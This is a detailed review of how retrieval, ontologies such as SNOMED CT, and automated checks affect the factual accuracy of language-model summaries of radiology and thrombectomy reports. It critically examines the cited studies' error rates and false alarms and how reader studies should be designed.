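The best evidence on prompts comes from summaries for patients. In *Improving Health Literacy through Lay Summarization of Radiological Reports*, Evgin, Karadeniz and Yıldız (2026) tested two small models, the general model Qwen3.5-0.8B and BioBART, on 5,000 reports from four public collections. In one version, the model received the report and the clinical terms that Stanza, the tagger used in WGSum, extracted from it. In another, a program chose medical terms and added the first sentence of the Wikipedia article on each. A third version used Stanza's terms to search Wikipedia.

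The table shows scores on FENICE, which splits a summary into single claims and checks each against the report. Higher is better.

| Added to the report | Qwen, not fine-tuned | Qwen, fine-tuned | BioBART, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.32 | 0.42 | 0.66 |
| Extracted terms | 0.41 | 0.55 | 0.63 |
| Wikipedia definitions | 0.17 | 0.37 | 0.41 |
| Both | 0.05 | 0.28 | 0.29 |

Definitions lowered the score in all three cases. When Evgin and colleagues inspected the output, they found that the search sometimes returned an article on a different meaning of the word. A search for "mass", for example, could return the physical quantity. They had prompted the model to ignore unrelated material, but some still ended up in the summaries. Many of Stanza's longer terms had no matching article.

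FENICE probably overstates the harm, because it counts a correct explanation of a term as unsupported if the report doesn't contain it, although patients may need the explanation. Adding definitions alone hardly changed the untuned Qwen model's CheXbert F1 (0.892 to 0.889), so the model still reported the main findings about as well as before. But an impression is for doctors, who don't need definitions, so any definitions in it would be unnecessary at best.

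The benefit of extracted terms is less certain than it appears from the first column. Giving the untuned Qwen model three worked examples instead of extracted terms raised its score to 0.40, almost as much as the terms did. For the fine-tuned Qwen model, terms improved the FENICE score but lowered its score on SummaC, another measure of support, from 0.68 to 0.31. For BioBART, the stronger of the two models after fine-tuning, terms made the summaries easier to read but no more factual.

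Neither version used a medical ontology. Each UMLS identifier stands for one meaning, so definitions from UMLS should avoid some of the mix-ups if the linker picks the right concept. Evgin and colleagues mention an earlier system, LayForge, that added UMLS definitions, which improved readability and factuality but slightly lowered ROUGE scores.

Naming an ontology in the prompt is a much weaker form of grounding than retrieving or checking its content. *IHRAS*, a system that writes reports from chest X-ray images, instructs its language model to comply with SNOMED CT. This instruction supplies no SNOMED CT content, so the model has to rely on memory. Born and colleagues found that models often invent SNOMED CT codes when they write them from memory.

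### Similar reports as examples

*Case-matched retrieval improves textual alignment of LLM-generated radiology impressions* is the most direct test of retrieval for impressions. It studied CT scans for clots in the lungs, using 11,399 Mayo Clinic reports as the source of examples and another 599 for testing. A program turned each findings section into a vector, found the reports with the most similar vectors, and added three, five or ten pairs of findings and impressions to the prompt. GPT-4o learned from ten similar cases to leave out harmless findings.

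| | GPT-4o, ROUGE-1 | Llama 3.1-70B, ROUGE-1 |
|---|---|---|
| No examples | 35–37 | 25–37 |
| Similar reports as examples | 44–47 | 37–50 |

The ranges cover different numbers of examples and different settings for the randomness of the output. Randomly chosen examples also helped, but less, so the similarity of the cases matters.

A radiologist then reviewed the 50 lowest-scoring impressions from each model. Five of GPT-4o's and nine of Llama's contained hallucinations. GPT-4o's most common fault, in 37 of the 50, was poor prioritisation or redundant detail. The researchers did not count hallucinations in impressions written without examples, so they can't tell whether retrieval reduced them. A low score doesn't always mean the impression is poor. For one patient, GPT-4o listed a 12 by 7 mm thyroid nodule and recommended an ultrasound scan, while the radiologist's impression only described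 a negative chest without an acute clot. GPT-4o's draft scored 0.06 out of 1 on ROUGE-L, but many doctors would want to know about the nodule.

Adding examples to a prompt can raise both ROUGE and the number of factual errors, though the model evidently matters. *RadTimeline* describes a 2024 study in which examples improved the ROUGE-L of Llama 3 70B, but human readers found more factual errors. In another 2024 study it describes, GPT-4 with examples wrote more complete summaries than experts did, with fewer errors.

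Retrieving a whole report also brings in findings unrelated to the new patient. *AR-RRG* (2026), which generates reports from images, warns that such material can lead to redundant descriptions and hallucinated lesions. To avoid this, *RA-RRG* (2025), which also works from images, retrieves short key phrases that a language model has cleaned up. A program that works from text could select reports by their medical content, using the method of Nützel and colleagues, who represent each report as a set of UMLS concepts and compare the sets.

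KERM, which also works from images, offers clearer evidence that retrieval can improve clinical content. *Hallucination Mitigating for Medical Report Generation* (Zhao, Xia and Li, 2026) describes how the system draws on 100,000 statements collected from the MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert training data. For a new X-ray, KERM retrieves the ten statements that best match the image and keeps the five that best fit the patient's history and the reason for the examination. A 7-billion-parameter image model then writes the report. Zhao and colleagues also trained this model with two rewards, one for agreement with the reference report on CheXpert labels and one for similarity to it as judged by GPT-3.5.

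| KERM on MIMIC-CXR | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No retrieval, no rewards | 0.296 | 0.163 | 0.153 |
| Rewards only | 0.322 | 0.253 | 0.282 |
| Rewards and retrieval | 0.394 | 0.436 | 0.415 |

The last two rows differ only in retrieval, so the rise from 0.282 to 0.415 is a fair estimate of its effect. Most of the rise came from better recall, the share of the reference's observations that the model reported. KERM mainly reduced omissions, although Zhao and colleagues present it as a remedy for hallucinations. Its precision was still low, below the 0.458 of an earlier system. A text summariser would probably gain less, because it receives the findings in words.

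### Steering decoding towards SNOMED CT

Few studies compare the same large language model with and without an ontology, and none appears to have done so for radiology impressions with SNOMED CT, UMLS or RadLex. The most detailed comparison, *Ontology-Constrained Generation of Domain-Specific Clinical Summaries* (Mehenni, 2025), uses other hospital notes. It is a master's thesis at Polytechnique Montréal that builds on a conference paper with the same title by Mehenni and Zouaq (2024).

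MedCAT first links each note to concepts in SNOMED CT. A program then adds the more general concepts above each match and selects the most frequent ones. For each selected concept, called the base concept, the language model receives the note and an instruction to extract the related information in one short sentence, or to answer "N/A" if there is none. The prompt also lists the concept's SNOMED CT properties, which for fever are body temperature and a value above the reference range.

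While the model writes this sentence, diverse beam search keeps ten partial versions and favours differences between them. At regular intervals, every ten tokens in the 2024 paper, MedCAT links the newly written text and the program calculates three scores for each version:

H = 3 × (concepts in the new text that lie below the base concept) / (all concepts in the new text)

P = (concepts in the new text that are properties of the base concept) / (concepts in the new text × properties of the base concept) + ROUGE-2(new text, properties written as words)

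S = 10 × ROUGE-2(new text, clinical note)

H rewards text about the right kind of thing, such as "respiratory disease" when the base concept is "disease". P rewards text that mentions the concept's properties, and S rewards wording from the note. The factors 3 and 10 are the settings from the thesis's main experiments. The program then converts the scores of version i into a probability and mixes it with Bᵢ, the language model's own probability for that version:

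Oᵢ = exp(Hᵢ + Pᵢ + Sᵢ) / (sum of the same expression over all versions)

final scoreᵢ = w₀ × Bᵢ + w₁ × Oᵢ, where w₀ + w₁ = 1

In another example using the made-up findings, the base concept is "pleural effusion" and the only two versions are "small left pleural effusion" and "small right pleural effusion". The model wrongly gives the right-sided version a probability of 0.6 and the left-sided version 0.4. If MedCAT recognises the side-specific concepts, both lie below "pleural effusion", so H is 3 for both. P doesn't distinguish them either. For simplicity, ROUGE-2 here is the share of a version's word pairs that occur in the findings. All three pairs in the left-sided version do, so its S is 10. Only "pleural effusion" matches in the right-sided version, so its S is 3.3. O is then 0.999 for left and 0.001 for right. With equal weights, the final scores are 0.70 for left and 0.30 for right,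 so the program picks the correct side.

This correction came entirely from the comparison with the note, not from the ontology. The same comparison can't restore "possible" when the summary drops it, because every word pair in "pneumonia in the right lower lobe" also occurs in the findings. The language model then writes the final summary from the extracted sentences without steering, so errors can return at that step.

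Mehenni tested the extraction step on 5,005 notes from 775 admissions in MIMIC-III, a collection from the intensive care units of a Boston hospital. The notes included nursing notes, radiology reports and electrocardiogram reports. To limit computation, Mehenni chose only admissions with at most ten notes, none longer than 2,048 tokens. Four Llama-based models, with 3 or 8 billion parameters, each extracted information about five concepts per note. A judge model, Prometheus 2, then compared pairs of answers and chose the one that the note supported better. Its choice sometimes depended on the order of the answers, so Mehenni had it compare each pair in both orders.

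The table shows how often the first method in each heading won, leaving out ties and unreadable verdicts. A value of 50% means the two methods won equally often. Greedy search always picks the most probable next token.

| Model | Diverse beam search against greedy search | Ontology steering against greedy search | Ontology steering against diverse beam search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 3 billion parameters | 55% | 58% | 54% |
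| Llama 3, 8 billion parameters | 54% | 60% | 57% |
| medicine-Llama3-8B | 62% | 60% | 48% |
| OpenBioLLM-8B | 73% | 81% | 63% |

The last column is the fairest test because both methods keep several versions. Steering clearly beat plain diverse beam search for one model, beat it by less for two others, and did slightly worse for the fourth. A win rate doesn't measure the number of hallucinations, because both answers in a pair may be correct or both wrong.

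Mehenni and Zouaq measured this more directly. They had two small models, Phi-3 and Zephyr, summarise 400 hospital stays, and counted the SNOMED CT concepts in each summary that did not occur in the notes.

| Concepts absent from the notes | Phi-3 | Zephyr |
|---|---|---|
| One ordinary prompt | 45.7% | 45.4% |
| Steered extraction | 38.5% | 45.0% |
| Steered extraction, keeping only relevant concepts | 38.0% | 43.8% |

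The share fell by 7.7 percentage points for Phi-3 but only 1.6 for Zephyr. The starting values are probably too high, since a linker can assign different identifiers to the same idea in a note and a summary. The count also misses left-right errors and lost negations. Besides using the ontology, the new method prompts the model about one concept at a time, while the baseline summarises everything at once, so the comparison doesn't isolate the ontology's effect.

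A separate test of 1,000 extracted sentences kept the questions the same and used an entailment model to score support. Both language models averaged 0.83 with greedy search. Diverse beam search raised the average to 0.85 for Phi-3 and 0.87 for Zephyr, and steering raised it to 0.90 for both, so part of the gain again came from beam search. The entailment model had no medical training, and no clinician checked the output in either study.

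The thesis also measured how much each score contributed on 100 notes. H had the largest effect, which suggests that the "is a" relations of SNOMED CT help. P added little, since few SNOMED CT concepts have such properties. With the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, the complete method won only 47% of comparisons with a version without P.

One of Mehenni's examples, with the base concept "disease", suggests how steering can go wrong. Greedy search and diverse beam search both answered "N/A", while the steered model reported a low fever and "incision site infections (CDI)" at two places. Mehenni counts this answer as correct, but nurses commonly write "CDI" for a dressing or wound that is clean, dry and intact. If the note used it that way, the steered model reported a healthy wound as infected, and H would have rewarded the error because an infection is a disease. H never rewards "N/A",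 and Mehenni notes that the method can produce irrelevant answers when the note doesn't mention the concept.

Radiology was also one of the weaker areas when Mehenni used the method to write summaries for particular specialties. A classifier scored each summary from 0 to 1 for how well it fitted its specialty. For radiology, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model scored 0.76 with an ordinary prompt and at most 0.72 with the method, although the two medical models improved a lot.

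### Checking and revising the draft

A check after generation needs no access to the model's probabilities, so it also works with commercial models. The prompt should limit the checker to errors detectable from the text alone. *A Multi-Pass Large Language Model Framework for Precise and Efficient Radiology Report* (2025) does this for reports that already contain findings and an impression. It prompts a model to find direct conflicts, such as different sides of the body or different measurements, and interpretations that the report contradicts. The model must quote the wrong statement and explain the error, so a radiologist can verify the objection quickly.

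*Error Correction in Radiology Reports* (2024) divides the task into three steps, in which a model decides whether a report contains an error, finds the sentence containing it and then rewrites the report. The prompts can include similar reports, which may help the model recognise unusual statements. But an unusual statement can be true of the patient, so the revised impression should be based only on the findings.

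*RadTimeline* describes a 2024 study with Llama 3 70B in which a second pass by a language model could correct errors about whether a finding was present, but hardly helped with errors about whether it had changed. A checker for impressions should therefore assess change, side and certainty separately.

*AgenticSum* (2026) divides the work of summarising clinical notes among several modules. On hospital notes, a judge model gave it the lowest hallucination rating of the systems compared, 1.88 on a scale from 1 to 5. This is weak evidence of safety, because the judge was a small language model and the rating can't be converted into a number of errors.

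If a checker wrongly flags 5% of supported statements, it will flag about 19% of faultless four-statement impressions (1 − 0.95⁴). A program that automatically revises flagged text may then make correct drafts worse. It's safer to show the flagged statements to the radiologist, or at least to check the revised text again.

### Knowledge graphs in medical question answering

A knowledge graph stores facts as links between concepts, such as a disease and its symptoms. *Mitigating hallucinations in healthcare AI* (Basu and Huynh, 2026) reviewed 44 studies published between January 2019 and April 2025, 12 of which used knowledge graphs. Some systems retrieved facts from a graph, some used its links to guide the model's reasoning, and others checked finished answers against it.

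In the studies that gave numbers, knowledge graphs reduced hallucinations by 25–45%, so a rate of 10% of answers would fall to 5.5–7.5%. Retrieval from documents reduced hallucinations by 30–50%, and having the model check its own answers improved accuracy by 20–35%. The knowledge graph results come from specialised medical question answering, where gains were larger on factual questions than on questions that require reasoning. A graph can supply general facts, such as a drug's side effects, but not findings about a particular patient, such as the size of an effusion, which are only in the report.

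The studies differed too much for Basu and Huynh to pool the results, and most reported only qualitative assessments. They rated 11 of the 44 studies as high quality. Their summary figures also need some care. For example, they describe the 85–95% figure for human review as a reduction in hallucinations in one place and as overall accuracy in another. The review is good evidence that structured knowledge can help a model answer medical questions, but it is not a basis for predicting the effect on impressions.

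### Errors and delays that grounding can add

General medical knowledge can turn into a false statement about the patient, as in Kale and colleagues' pancreatitis example. If a graph links pneumonia to pleural effusion, a model given the made-up findings could write "effusion due to pneumonia", although the effusion is on the left, the possible pneumonia is on the right, and the findings don't connect them. The prompt should therefore separate patient facts from general knowledge, and any check should use only the patient facts.

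Retrieving similar reports carries a different risk, because their details describe other patients. The more closely a retrieved case resembles the new one, the harder it is to notice that a detail such as "4 mm" or "stable" came from the wrong report. *Grounded Multimodal Retrieval-Augmented Drafting of Radiology Impressions Using Case-Based Similarity Search* (Samanta, 2026) describes a system that uses images and text, makes the model cite the retrieved cases and produces no draft when its confidence is low. The citations help a radiologist trace a statement, but a citation to another patient's report doesn't show that the statement is true of this patient.

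Retrieval can also return the same patient's older reports. The Mayo Clinic collection had 11,998 reports on 10,681 patients, and the researchers split it by report, so some test patients may have had an earlier report among the examples. In practice, an older report would be useful for comparison if the prompt labelled it with its date, but without that label the model could copy a finding that has since resolved.

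All four methods take extra time, but steered decoding is probably the slowest. For a findings section with 12 concepts, Mehenni's method needs 12 extractions, each with ten versions that MedCAT processes repeatedly, and then a final pass to write the summary. Running the extractions in parallel shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the total computation. Basu and Huynh also list delay as a drawback of self-checking. The Mayo Clinic study didn't measure delay, so it doesn't show whether retrieval is fast enough for routine hospital use.

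### Whether stronger models still benefit

Most of these results come from small models. Qwen3.5-0.8B has under a billion parameters, and Mehenni's largest models have 8 billion. GPT-4o, released in 2024, is well behind current models. In *Multi-step retrieval and reasoning improves radiology question answering with large language models* (2025), repeated searches helped small and medium-sized models most. This result may not fully apply to summarising, which depends less on stored medical knowledge than answering questions does.

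Mehenni's results are mixed on whether steering helps weaker models more. The judge preferred the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model's answers to OpenBioLLM's in 69.5% of comparisons with diverse beam search but only 52.9% with steering, so steering helped OpenBioLLM, the weaker model, more. However, the larger of the two general Llama models gained slightly more from steering than the smaller one, perhaps because it produced better versions to choose from.

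The likely benefit depends on what the added material contains. A definition of pleural effusion should add little, because a strong model can already define the term. Examples from a particular hospital should remain useful however capable the model becomes, because they show how radiologists there word their impressions and which harmless findings they leave out, which the model has no other way to learn. Checking drafts against the findings should also remain somewhat useful as long as drafts contain errors, but it will find fewer of them as models improve.

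Rare errors also make any further gain hard to measure. Suppose 1.0% of impressions contained unsupported content, the rate residents found in restructured radiography reports. If an ontology cut that rate to 0.5%, researchers would need about 4,700 impressions drafted with the ontology and as many without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. None of the studies above had people check nearly that many impressions.

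## Summarising procedure reports

Most research on grounding uses diagnostic reports, in which radiologists describe what they saw. A procedure report describes what doctors did, including the steps they took, the devices they used, the number of attempts, the times, any complications and how well the treatment worked. A summary can get any of these wrong, or report a step as done when the doctors only planned it.

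### Planned, attempted and completed steps

In a thrombectomy, doctors remove a clot from a brain artery to treat a stroke. They usually guide a catheter up from the groin, and each attempt to pull out the clot is called a pass. They grade the result on the TICI scale, which runs from 0 (no blood flow beyond the blockage) through 1, 2a, 2b and 2c to 3 (complete flow).

Suppose a report's findings are "Access through the right groin. Left middle cerebral artery blocked. First pass unsuccessful, clot removed on second pass. Small bleed, stopped by itself. Stent in left carotid artery considered but not placed. TICI 2b." A model summarises them as "Clot removed from right middle cerebral artery in one pass. Stent placed in carotid artery. TICI 3. No complications."

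The summary names the wrong side, perhaps because "right" appears in the findings to describe the groin. It also gets the number of passes and the grade wrong, and incorrectly reports no bleed. The false mention of a stent may be the most dangerous error, because patients with a new stent usually need drugs that prevent clotting, and these could make a bleed worse.

Other kinds of clinical summary also confuse plans with actions. *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* (Williams, Bains and colleagues, 2025) covers 100 emergency visits and describes summaries that reported a drug as given when a doctor had only ordered it, or an interim plan as the final one. A model can also invent a whole procedure. The annotator instructions in *A Data-Centric Approach To Generate Faithful and High Quality Patient Summaries* (2024) include a separate label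 for this error and give the example of a stomach endoscopy that is not in the source text.

The order of steps also matters, because many steps are possible only after others. *A Neurosymbolic Approach for Constructing Planning Domain Models from Clinical Narratives* (2026) uses a language model to extract the actions from 2,660 operative notes by nine surgeons, and works out what must be true before each action and what changes after it. A program could use these conditions and effects to reject a summary in which doctors remove a device before inserting it. But it could not detect the invented stent, because placing a stent is a possible step in a thrombectomy.

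### Thrombectomy reports in Berlin

The most detailed evidence on summarising procedure reports for clinicians comes from *Comparing performance of seven fine-tuned open-source large language models*, the study of clot-removal reports by Eminovic, Lindholz and colleagues (2025). They fine-tuned seven open models on 1,900 German reports and tested them on another 100, all written at the Charité hospital in Berlin between 2013 and 2024. The prompt defined every TICI grade but contained no example summary.

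Four models had the highest automatic scores. A radiology resident compared their summaries with the original findings and consulted an experienced neuroradiologist about discrepancies. The ranges show the lowest and highest values among the four models.

| Detail | Summaries that mention it | Completely correct when mentioned |
|---|---|---|
| Treated vessel | 71–84 of 100 | 59–64% |
| Side of the vessel | 54–64 of 100 | 70–79% |
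| Number of passes | 38–56 of 100 | 41–76% |
| Relevant extra information, such as complications | 13–20 of 53 | 31–50% |

The models did worst on the extra information. Only 53 reports contained any, so the four models together should have included it in 212 summaries. They mentioned it in 72 and got it completely right in 29, or 14% of the 212. All four models also gave a TICI grade for the patient mentioned earlier, whose bleed they had reported as absent, although the findings contained no grade.

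Eminovic and colleagues scored only the 83 reports whose findings already included a TICI grade, and the models gave the correct grade in 66–71% of them. They present this as a test of whether a model can infer the grade from a description of the procedure, but a model could often have copied it from the findings. That makes 66–71% a poor result, though a summary that left the grade out also counted as wrong.

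The models clearly differed only in how they reported the number of passes. Gemma-2-9b mentioned it most often, in 56 summaries, but was correct in only 23. Mistral-7b-instruct mentioned it in 38 and was correct in 29. The findings did not always state the number, and Gemma seems to have given an unsupported number more often. A hospital that judged the summaries on completeness alone would therefore favour Gemma, even though it gave more wrong numbers.

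Between 23% and 25% of each model's summaries contained a hallucination. One model described a successful treatment as unsuccessful. The shares given earlier, 45% for the wrong side and 31% for the wrong vessel, are fractions of 114 counted items, but the radiologists flagged only 96 summaries. The six basic types of error account for 100 of these items. The other 14 come from rows for summaries with two errors, and these rows seem to count the same seven summaries twice. Without them, the wrong side would account for 51% of the errors. About one in eight of all 400 summaries named the wrong side.

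Word-overlap scores revealed little of this. One of the seven models scored clearly lower than the rest, but the four that the radiologists checked had very similar scores. BioMistral-7b had the highest ROUGE-1, 47 out of 100, yet it was one of the two models with the most hallucinations, and fewer than half of the pass counts it gave were right. Eminovic and colleagues also note that some of the reference impressions were incomplete.

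All seven models were small, with at most 9 billion parameters, and the researchers stored the models' weights at reduced precision to save memory. Current models would probably make fewer errors. The test was also too small to compare the models closely, with only about an even chance of detecting a 10-percentage-point difference between two of them.

### Checking a wrong-side summary against an ontology

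Eminovic and colleagues suggest several remedies, including "knowledge constraints", which would limit a model to a curated collection of validated anatomical and procedural facts. They did not test these constraints, which could stop a model from inventing an artery but would not correct the side in the made-up summary, because the right middle cerebral artery exists too. The constraints also would not have caught another of their examples, in which a model named the pericallosal artery, a real vessel that was not in the findings.

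SNOMED CT describes procedures in more detail than a list of valid terms does. According to SNOMED International's *Procedure Attributes*, a procedure can have a method, a site, a device and other properties. The clot removal in the example would look roughly like this:

method = removal; direct morphology = thrombus; indirect procedure site = left middle cerebral artery; using device = the device that pulled out the clot

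The site is "indirect" because the doctors remove the clot, not the artery. If they also place a stent, that action gets its own group with its own method, device and site, so a program can tell which artery each action involved. If the draft named the wrong side, its description would have a different site from the description based on the findings, and a program could detect the error. The ontology only provides a common format for the comparison.

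This format's listed attributes don't include the number of passes, the times, any complications or the outcome grade, which are among the most important facts about a thrombectomy. A record could store a complication as a separate finding, but a count such as "two passes" needs a field outside the procedure's definition.

A procedure code in a patient's record means by default that the procedure was completed, according to SNOMED International's *Situation with Explicit Context Modeling*. If a linker finds "stent" in "stent considered but not placed" and records only the procedure code, the record will wrongly state that the patient has a stent. SNOMED International's *Procedure with Explicit Context* describes an attribute that prevents this by marking a procedure as planned, completed or not done. In *Procedure Not Performed Reason* (2025), HL7, which sets standards for exchanging health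 records, lists SNOMED CT codes for procedures that doctors never started or did not complete.

A linker for procedures would therefore need labels such as planned, attempted, completed and abandoned, as well as present, absent and uncertain. No published summariser appears to use SNOMED CT's procedure model in this way.

### Extracting the fields from the findings

A simpler safeguard is a short form with fields for the vessel, side, passes, grade and complications. A program fills in the form once from the findings and once from the draft, then compares the two.

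| Field | Findings | Draft | Attribute in SNOMED CT's procedure model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vessel | Middle cerebral artery | Middle cerebral artery | Site |
| Side of the vessel | Left | **Right** | Part of the site |
| Passes | 2 | **1** | None |
| TICI grade | 2b | **3** | None |
| Complication | Small bleed | **None** | None; needs a separate finding |
| Carotid stent | Not done | **Done** | Procedure context |

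The form would reveal all five errors if the program filled it in correctly. The form needs a separate field for the side of the groin, because a program that only searched the findings for "right" would find the word and accept the draft.

*Llama 3.1 405B Is Comparable to GPT-4 for Extraction of Data* (Lehnen, Kürsch and colleagues, 2025) tested how well language models fill in such a form. The study used a form with 28 fields and German thrombectomy reports, 100 from one hospital and 30 from another, and took a neuroradiologist's entries as correct. Each cell shows the percentage of correct entries, first for GPT-4 and then for Llama 3.1 405B.

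| Field | First hospital | Second hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Side of the blockage | 98 / 97 | 93 / 97 |
| Location of the blockage | 87 / 90 | 90 / 87 |
| TICI grade | 93 / 97 | 93 / 97 |
| Bleed inside the skull | 93 / 95 | 100 / 100 |
| Number of passes | 91 / 89 | 47 / 60 |
| Time of the last pass | 61 / 63 | 53 / 63 |

The results for side and grade are good enough to be useful. The number of passes was much less reliable at the second hospital, so a hospital would have to test the form on its own reports. The figures for bleeds are less impressive than they look, because only 17 of the first 100 patients had one, so always answering "no" would have been right for 83% of them.

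Models may get details right more often when asked for one at a time than when writing a summary. In Berlin, the fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B gave the correct side in 70% of the summaries that mentioned one. The similar Llama 3 8B, without fine-tuning, filled in the side correctly for 94% of reports from Lehnen and colleagues' first hospital. But it was correct for only 73% at the second, so differences between the reports could also explain the gap.

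The form also allowed "missing" as an answer for some fields, including the TICI grade, so a model didn't have to make up a grade the way the Berlin models did for the patient with the bleed. This doesn't stop all guessing, though. In over 90% of cases, two of the smaller models answered that the patient had received aspirin, although doctors had given it in only 9%. Lehnen and colleagues suspect that these models relied on how commonly doctors use the drug instead of on the report.

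### False alarms when comparing fields

Even with an accurate form, most alarms can be false if errors are rare. Suppose a program extracts the correct side from 97% of findings and always identifies the side in the draft correctly. If 130 of 1,000 drafts name the wrong side, which is close to the Berlin rate, the program would catch about 126 of them and wrongly flag about 26 of the 870 correct drafts, so most alarms would be real. If a better summariser named the wrong side in only 10 of the 1,000 drafts, the program would still catch nearly all the errors, but about 30 of its 40 alarms would be false.

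*Detecting Laterality Errors in Combined Radiographic Studies* (Weng, Chou and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern in human errors. The study examined 10,000 X-ray reports from three branches of a hospital in Taiwan, and 1.2% of the reports contained a wrong-side error. The researchers compared each report with the doctor's order in two ways. They either gave both texts to GPT-4o, or had GPT-4o extract the body parts and sides for a program to compare using hand-written rules. The rules specify, for example, that an X-ray of the knee can also show the thigh bone and the shin bone.

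| Method | Share of errors caught | Share of alarms that were real |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone, real reports | 89% | 22% |
| GPT-4o with rules, real reports | 89% | 70% |
| GPT-4o alone, planted errors | 95% | 98% |
| GPT-4o with rules, planted errors | 93% | nearly 100% |

Both methods looked almost perfect on the test set with planted errors, where wrong-side errors were far more common than in practice. On real reports, about four in five alarms from GPT-4o alone were false. Adding rules greatly reduced the share of false alarms without causing more errors to be missed. For thrombectomy summaries, similar rules could distinguish the access route from the treated artery.

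The program that fills in the form should also differ from the one that writes the summary. If the same model does both, it may confuse the groin with the artery both times, and comparing the form with the summary then won't reveal the error.

### Finding complications that a summary denies

Complications are harder to check than sides because doctors describe them in so many ways. In *Deep sight*, Wiest, Ferber and colleagues (2024) used language models to look for bleeding, perforation and aspiration (inhaled fluid or stomach contents) in colonoscopy reports. On 501 test reports, GPT-4 correctly identified 91% of those with a complication and 96% of those without one, compared with 67% and 85% for a keyword search. A Llama 2 model fine-tuned on German text reached 89% and 93%, and could run on the hospital's own computers.

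A hospital could run such a detector on the findings and flag any summary that denies a complication the detector has found. Whether this would have caught the bleed in the Berlin example depends on how the detector defines a bleed. Wiest and colleagues counted a bleed only if it needed treatment, which would exclude the Berlin one because it stopped by itself. Lehnen and colleagues' form covers any bleed inside the skull, however small, but not a bleed in the groin. Doctors at each hospital therefore have to decide which complications a summary must mention before anyone can automate the check.

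When Wiest and colleagues reviewed the misclassified reports, they found that many errors came from ambiguous descriptions in the reports and that outright hallucinations were rare. Asking doctors to complete a form during the procedure would avoid some of these errors, but Wiest and colleagues consider this inconvenient and hard to introduce. An earlier paper, *Keyword-augmented and semi-automatic generation of FESS reports* (2022), describes a system that generated reports from keywords that surgeons supplied during sinus operations. The surgeons still had to correct the drafts.

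### Operation and endoscopy reports

There is very little evidence on summarising other procedure reports. Most studies are about extracting data, writing for patients or generating reports from video, so they provide only indirect evidence on writing impressions for clinicians.

Data extraction has the strongest results. *Artificial intelligence for perioperative precision in surgical oncology* (2026), a review, describes a study in which GPT-4 extracted 26 items for a breast cancer registry with 97.1% accuracy and cut the median time from 15.5 minutes to 1.2. In another study, of lung operations, GPT-4o was 96.6% accurate but had an F1 score of only 88.2%. The gap could arise if most answers were "no", as with the bleeds in the thrombectomy reports. According to the review, such systems still need human checks and error analysis for each field.

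Riedel, Meyer and colleagues (2025), in *AI‐driven simplification of surgical reports in gynecologic oncology*, had GPT-4 rewrite 20 reports of abdominal operations for patients. Three specialists gave the new versions a median of 5 out of 5 for ease of understanding, but only 3 for accuracy and 2 for completeness. Of the 20 patients, 18 reported understanding the new version well or very well, but a patient would have little chance of noticing a change like the one in the published example, where the surgeon felt one hardened lymph node and GPT-4 described several enlarged ones.

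A report can also be complete but incorrect. In *Vision-language models for automated video analysis and documentation in laparoscopic surgery* (2025), models wrote operation reports from video. For the step in which surgeons clip and cut the gallbladder's duct and artery, GPT-4o's reports were 93% complete but only 7% correct. A text summariser has an easier task because the surgeon has already described the step. Still, a check only for the presence of each required item would have accepted most of these reports.

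Dates are a weak point in summaries of whole hospital stays. In *Automated Brief Hospital Course Summarization in Cardiac Surgery* (Gao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), 15 heart surgeons rated summaries for ten patients who had bypass surgery. The average ratings were acceptable, but low correctness scores clustered on statements about which day after the operation something happened. A program can calculate that day from the recorded dates, so the language model doesn't have to work it out.

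## Testing draft impressions with radiologists and reviewing them in use

Before a hospital uses a summariser, it needs to know how often the drafts are wrong, how serious the errors are and whether the radiologist who signs the report will notice them. Automatic scores agree too weakly with radiologists' judgements to answer these questions. The usual test is a reader study, in which clinicians judge a sample of drafts.

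### Designing a reader study

The researchers start with reports the summariser was not trained on. For each report, they collect the impression the radiologist wrote and a draft from every system being compared. They remove anything that reveals who or what wrote each impression, shuffle the impressions and give them to the readers.

The radiologists' impressions serve as a control, because people make errors too and the error rate of the drafts means little without a human baseline. In *A Multimodal AI Assistant for Longitudinal Chest X-Ray Reporting* (2025), a study of reports generated from images, 95.4% of the generated reports had no critical error, compared with 97.0% of the radiologists' reports.

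It also matters who writes the human impressions used for comparison. Khatami, Abbaspour-Raddakheli and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Role of AI in Enhancing Nuclear Medicine Report Impressions*, compared impressions that GPT-4o and trainees wrote for PET/CT reports. Three specialists, who did not know the source, rated 92% of GPT-4o's impressions and 91% of the trainees' as correct. Residents with little experience of nuclear medicine were correct in 22 of 26 cases, and the more experienced fellows in 69 of 74. Matching trainees doesn't show that a model would match a specialist. GPT-4o and the trainees also summarised different reports, 100 each, so one set may have been easier.

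Readers should judge each draft against the findings before they see the reference impression, because those who see the reference first will tend to treat every difference from it as an error. A reader can first mark every statement in the draft that the findings do not support, then go through the findings with the clinical question in mind and mark anything important that the draft leaves out. Comparing the draft with the reference impression may then reveal an omission the reader overlooked.

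Each error then needs a grade for possible harm, since radiologists consider many differences harmless. The sample should also include some texts without planted errors, which take little work to add and show how often readers object to correct text. Corbière and colleagues used 16 such CT reports, in which their radiologists logged only three errors in 32 readings.

At least two readers should judge each draft independently, after practising on cases outside the study. A third can settle disagreements, but the researchers should report how closely the readers agreed before that step. They should also repeat the test at a second hospital, where radiologists word their reports differently.

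### How many reports a study needs

Suppose a summariser makes a certain error in a share p₁ of its drafts, and the developers hope that a new version will reduce this to p₂. If each version summarises a separate group of reports, the number of reports needed per group is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The value 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level, and 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, the chance of detecting the improvement if it is real.

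| Error rate before | Error rate after | Calculation | Reports per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 12.5% | 7.84 × (0.1875 + 0.1094) / 0.125² | about 150 |
| 1.5% | 0.75% | 7.84 × (0.0148 + 0.0074) / 0.0075² | about 3,100 |

The error rate halves in both rows, but the second study needs about twenty times as many reports as the first. The 25% rate is close to the share of thrombectomy summaries that contained a hallucination in the Berlin study, and 1.5% is the share of restructured CT reports that contained unsupported content.

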